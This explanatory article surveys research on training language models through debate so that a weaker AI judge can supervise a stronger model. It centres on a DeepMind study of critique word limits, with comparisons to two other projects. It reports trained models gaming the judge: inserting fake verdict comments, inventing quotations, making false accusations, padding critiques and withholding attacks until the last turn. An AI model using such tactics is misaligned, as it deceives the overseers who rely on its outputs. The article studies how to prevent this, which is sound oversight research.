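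Early training runs measured only whether the judge became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find an improvement, after an earlier attempt at another laboratory had found no significant gain. In both studies, the experimenters assigned each debater one of two answers to defend, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. These runs therefore can't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

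*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests that directly. It is also the best evidence so far on what a writing limit does during training.

### The training game

Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob reads her solution and writes a critique, and a judge decides whether her final answer is right. One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems. The debating model starts slightly below that and soon passes it, so the experiment simulates a weaker supervisor training a stronger system.

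The team samples the judge's verdict eight times. If six verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Bob's critique also has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. His instructions state the limit, and the training subtracts a penalty proportional to the excess. If *r* is Alice's share of the verdicts and λ is the penalty per word, then

Bob's reward = 1 − *r* − λ·max(0, words − limit).

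Bob can therefore increase his reward by breaking the limit if the extra words win enough verdicts. If λ were 0.01, for example, 20 extra words would lower his reward by 0.2, but winning two more of the eight verdicts would raise it by 0.25.

The limit applies only to what Bob shows the judge. Both debaters can reason privately at any length, and Alice's solution has no word limit. Christiano argues that a small enough set of messages contains no harmful one, but even a 50-word limit allows far too many possible messages for that argument to apply. The limit is there to stop Bob from winning when the mathematics doesn't support him.

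For comparison, the team trained Alice without Bob against the same judge, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team also trained her with verified rewards, where software compares her final answer with the known correct answer.

### What Alice learned without an opponent

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write for the judge instead of solving the problem. She inserted comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

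In one example, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile one by one during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice answered 128, the number of possible sets of leftover letters among the first seven. She assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others, and counting these cases too gives 704. Alice also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob in that run, and the judge accepted her answer.

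The team measures such failures with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* and *FN* be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and let *FP* and *TN* be the same for wrong answers. Then

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The coefficient falls whichever debater is fooling the judge, as this invented example with 70 right and 30 wrong answers shows:

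| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Fooled by Alice | 70 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Fooled by Bob | 5 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the baseline, MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising.

### What changed when Bob could reply

With Bob's capped critiques, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice reached a slightly higher peak accuracy on problems that the training had not used:

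| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and verified rewards. The team considers it more important that, after peaking, accuracy fell in the baseline but stayed near its peak with debate. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so stopping training at the peak would be partly luck.

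The two-point difference at the peak is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The team calculated a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which the team acknowledges makes the figure overconfident. Debate also needed more training steps. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

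Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. In most runs the team told him to confirm right solutions, yet he learned the same habits as when they told him to argue against Alice. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real, but this seldom won him a majority of the verdicts.

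A short critique could expose a subtle error. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. She showed that the first quantity, *E*, must be at least 3.62, then assumed that it could equal 3.62. Bob replied in about 70 words that this value was impossible, because a cubic equation would then have one real root when the problem required three. The judge could check this easily, because at that value the three roots would all have to be equal, and since their product is 1, *E* would have to be 3 rather than 3.62. Alice's answer was about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97.

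Bob's objection works much like the pointer in cross-examination. But the judge wrote a very long evaluation before ruling against Alice, so checking a critique can take a lot of writing even when the critique is short.

### Fifty words or 150

According to the paper's appendix, training behaviour and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits. The 74.7% figure pools four runs, one for each limit and one with different instructions for Bob. The paper doesn't give a separate accuracy for each limit.

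One run per limit is too few to rule out a modest difference between limits. The lower end of the 95% interval for the pooled debate runs is about one point below their average. If the four runs contributed equally, the margin for a single run would be about two points, as large as debate's whole advantage over the baseline. The true margin is wider because repeated attempts at a problem are not independent.

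The team noticed that with a 150-word limit, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. A loose limit can therefore let Bob start exploiting the judge's weaknesses before accuracy falls.

The team did not find that Bob's critiques helped more at 150 words than at 50. This suggests that having no room to explain a subtle error, the main objection to short critiques, was not a serious problem in these runs. Competition mathematics may be unusually favourable to short critiques, though, because a critic can often refute a solution by naming one false step.

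### What happened without a limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The team attributes this to the judge's bias towards long answers. In its post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team also reports that accuracy collapsed during training.

A collapse is plausible because Alice learns only from differences in reward. Suppose right solutions usually win six of eight verdicts and wrong ones win two. A right solution then earns 0.5 more reward. If Bob wins almost all eight verdicts either way, that difference nearly disappears, and training does little to push Alice toward right answers.

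This finding is weaker evidence than the main results. The team gives no accuracy figures, training curves or number of runs for it. The runs also don't isolate length as the cause, since a longer critique has room for more objections, more false claims and more capital letters. A test where Bob adds neutral filler to a fixed critique would separate these effects. The team reports no results between a 150-word cap and no cap, so the game could break down at 200 words or at 2,000.

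There is some indirect evidence that tricks of this kind spread quickly. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. Exploiting a bias in the judge may work on every problem, whereas a method for solving one problem may be useless on the next. The length of Bob's messages could exploit such a bias, but the team ran this test only without Bob.

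### A weaker judge and a third turn

The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This left the judge little room to work through a problem, so it had to rely more on the debaters. MCC was least stable with Alice alone, more stable with Bob's critique, and most stable when Alice could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy followed the same order. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly the same as with the normal judge and only a critique.

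Preliminary runs showed no advantage from the third turn for the normal judge. This agrees with the fixed-model experiments in which speeches after the first critique added almost nothing. The weakened judge may have needed the rebuttal because Bob had learned to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the question, and wrote claims in capitals. A rebuttal let Alice contradict him, although she also used capitals and bold text.

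The extra turn added words as well as a chance to reply, so this test doesn't show that a critique and a rebuttal would have been better than two short critiques. The extra turn also gave Alice the last word, whereas in the two-turn debate Bob speaks last and can adapt his attack to a solution that Alice can no longer change.

The team also told the players to mislead the judge. Alice soon ignored this instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. With the weakened judge, a Bob told to mislead kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy still reached about the same peak. The DeepMind team would accept a dishonest Bob as long as he gives Alice an incentive to be right, because users of the trained model would see only Alice's solution.

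### Limiting Alice's steps did not help

In runs without Bob, the team also limited Alice, asking her to divide her solution into numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, and penalising her for breaking the format. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell faster, even though short steps should have been easier for the judge to check one at a time.

The team speculates that following the format left less capacity for the mathematics. Also, without Bob, the judge still had to look through every step, and Alice could split a false argument into tidy steps as easily as a true one.

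Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and rewarding the one it preferred also made results worse. The judge's preference depended partly on things other than correctness, and Alice learned to exploit this faster than in the baseline. In early tests, debates that allowed a draw, or that used a fixed critic instead of training Bob, did no better than the baseline.

### Spurious objections under a looser limit

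A concurrent project, which the DeepMind paper discusses, got higher accuracy from debate but a worse judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They capped each piece of text, including the debaters' private reasoning, at 768 tokens, or roughly 575 English words. This is nearly four times DeepMind's loosest limit for a critique.

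In the longer of two formats, Alice gave a solution, Bob criticised it, Alice replied, and Bob made a final statement. Bob learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes he agreed with Alice in his first critique and then attacked her in his final statement, when she could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and less often.

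Alice's accuracy still kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracy of a lone adviser and that of a model trained on known answers. Alice can still learn from a judge that rejects most right solutions if it rejects wrong ones even more often. If right solutions win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, a right solution is 15 percentage points more likely to win.

The comparison between the two projects is limited because they capped different things. DeepMind capped only Bob's visible words, while the Qwen project capped both visible words and reasoning. The DeepMind team argues that the Qwen project's cap on reasoning artificially weakened a model that could already solve most of the problems. The projects also used different models, judges and numbers of turns, and the Qwen plots come from a single random seed. The Qwen results show that a moderate cap does not necessarily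 prevent judge hacking, but they can't show that 768 tokens was too many.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same problem in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-*n* selection, in which a model produces many answers and keeps the one that scores highest out of *n* random picks. With 50 answers in order from worst to best, the chance of keeping the answer in position *i* is

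(*i*/50)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/50)^*n*.

For *n* = 10, the top answer's chance rises from 2% to about 18%. The group applied this method to Alice's solutions and, in reverse, to Bob's critiques, to strengthen either player separately. With up to 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question required about 52,500 pieces of text and cost roughly $500.

The debaters were mainly copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered with one word. On programming problems, selecting the judge's preferred solution made accuracy fall as the win rate rose. Adding a critique reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

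Extra text alone does not explain most of these gains. When the group gave Alice as many tokens for private thought as the longest debate transcript contained, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs. This is one of the few tests that separate the effect of an opponent's messages from the effect of using more text.

In the Arcadia experiment, choosing Bob's most damaging critiques did not significantly improve accuracy overall. This may be compatible with DeepMind's early tests, in which a fixed critic was no better than the baseline, because best-of-*n* selection is much weaker than a long training run. It can only pick from answers the model already produces, and it cannot teach Alice a trick that beats the same critic on every question. An untrained Bob may be good enough until Alice learns to exploit him. Arcadia's main analysis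 also covered only 28 questions, and its estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter.

Bob's only length limit was an instruction to write one to three paragraphs, and he could not reason privately. He often announced several flaws and then withdrew them while working through the code, which made the judge doubt a real flaw he found later. This suggests that a cap on visible words works better if Bob can discard his mistakes before the judge sees them.

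The useful part of a critique may be very short. In one example, Alice's program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In an unsuccessful critique, Bob tested several small networks and found that the formula seemed to fit. In a stronger one, he named the network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true answer was 4. The judge's confidence in Alice dropped to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end and then an average of four to reach the other. Bob's counterexample was valid, but he miscalculated the answer and the judge didn't notice. The useful part of his critique was the choice of network, which takes only a few characters to state.

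### Alternatives to a shorter critique

The DeepMind team regards its word limits as a compromise. The limits stop Bob from overwhelming the judge, but they may also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. Judging his critique is harder because the verdict depends only on Alice's final answer. Bob may correctly identify a bad step in a solution that still reaches the right number, so the judge may have to solve the problem again to know whether the flaw matters.

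Longer messages alone might not remove this difficulty. In a separate test, the team trained Bob with known answers while keeping Alice fixed. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

A stronger judge might tolerate longer critiques, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a larger judge, or a more varied group of judges, does not restore reliable supervision when checking an answer is harder than inventing a plausible one. Its evidence concerns judges who hear no opponent, and it treats debate as a separate way to expose errors. It recommends making the judge commit to an answer before using Alice's. In the DeepMind experiment, however, the judge failed to solve a third of the problems alone, so rejecting Alice's answer whenever it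 differed from the judge's would discard many right solutions.

Other rules could restrict what Bob says instead of how much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends rewarding critics for claims the judge can test, not for disagreement in general. It also suggests asking the judge, before giving a verdict, to name the strongest check that would settle the dispute. The software from the experiments with human judges would be enough to catch Bob's invented quotations, since it only has to compare them with Alice's solution.

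The Qwen researchers propose a large penalty when Alice can show that an objection is spurious, and simultaneous final statements so that neither side can save an attack for the end. The penalty is only as reliable as whoever decides that an objection is spurious. If the same judge decides, Alice may learn to win that argument dishonestly too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report mismatched incentives in a trained version of prover-estimator debate, even though they had carefully matched its rewards to the theory.

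Several short critiques may be better than one long one. In a follow-up to the Arcadia experiment, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques raised accuracy considerably, while selecting the harshest critique usually added little. Each critique can stay short and go to a fresh copy of the judge, but the total writing and reading grows with every copy.

A developer could also test whether a critic is useful before doing any of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests labelling a small sample of answers and comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone. If the critic is no better, extra words for rebuttals are unlikely to help.
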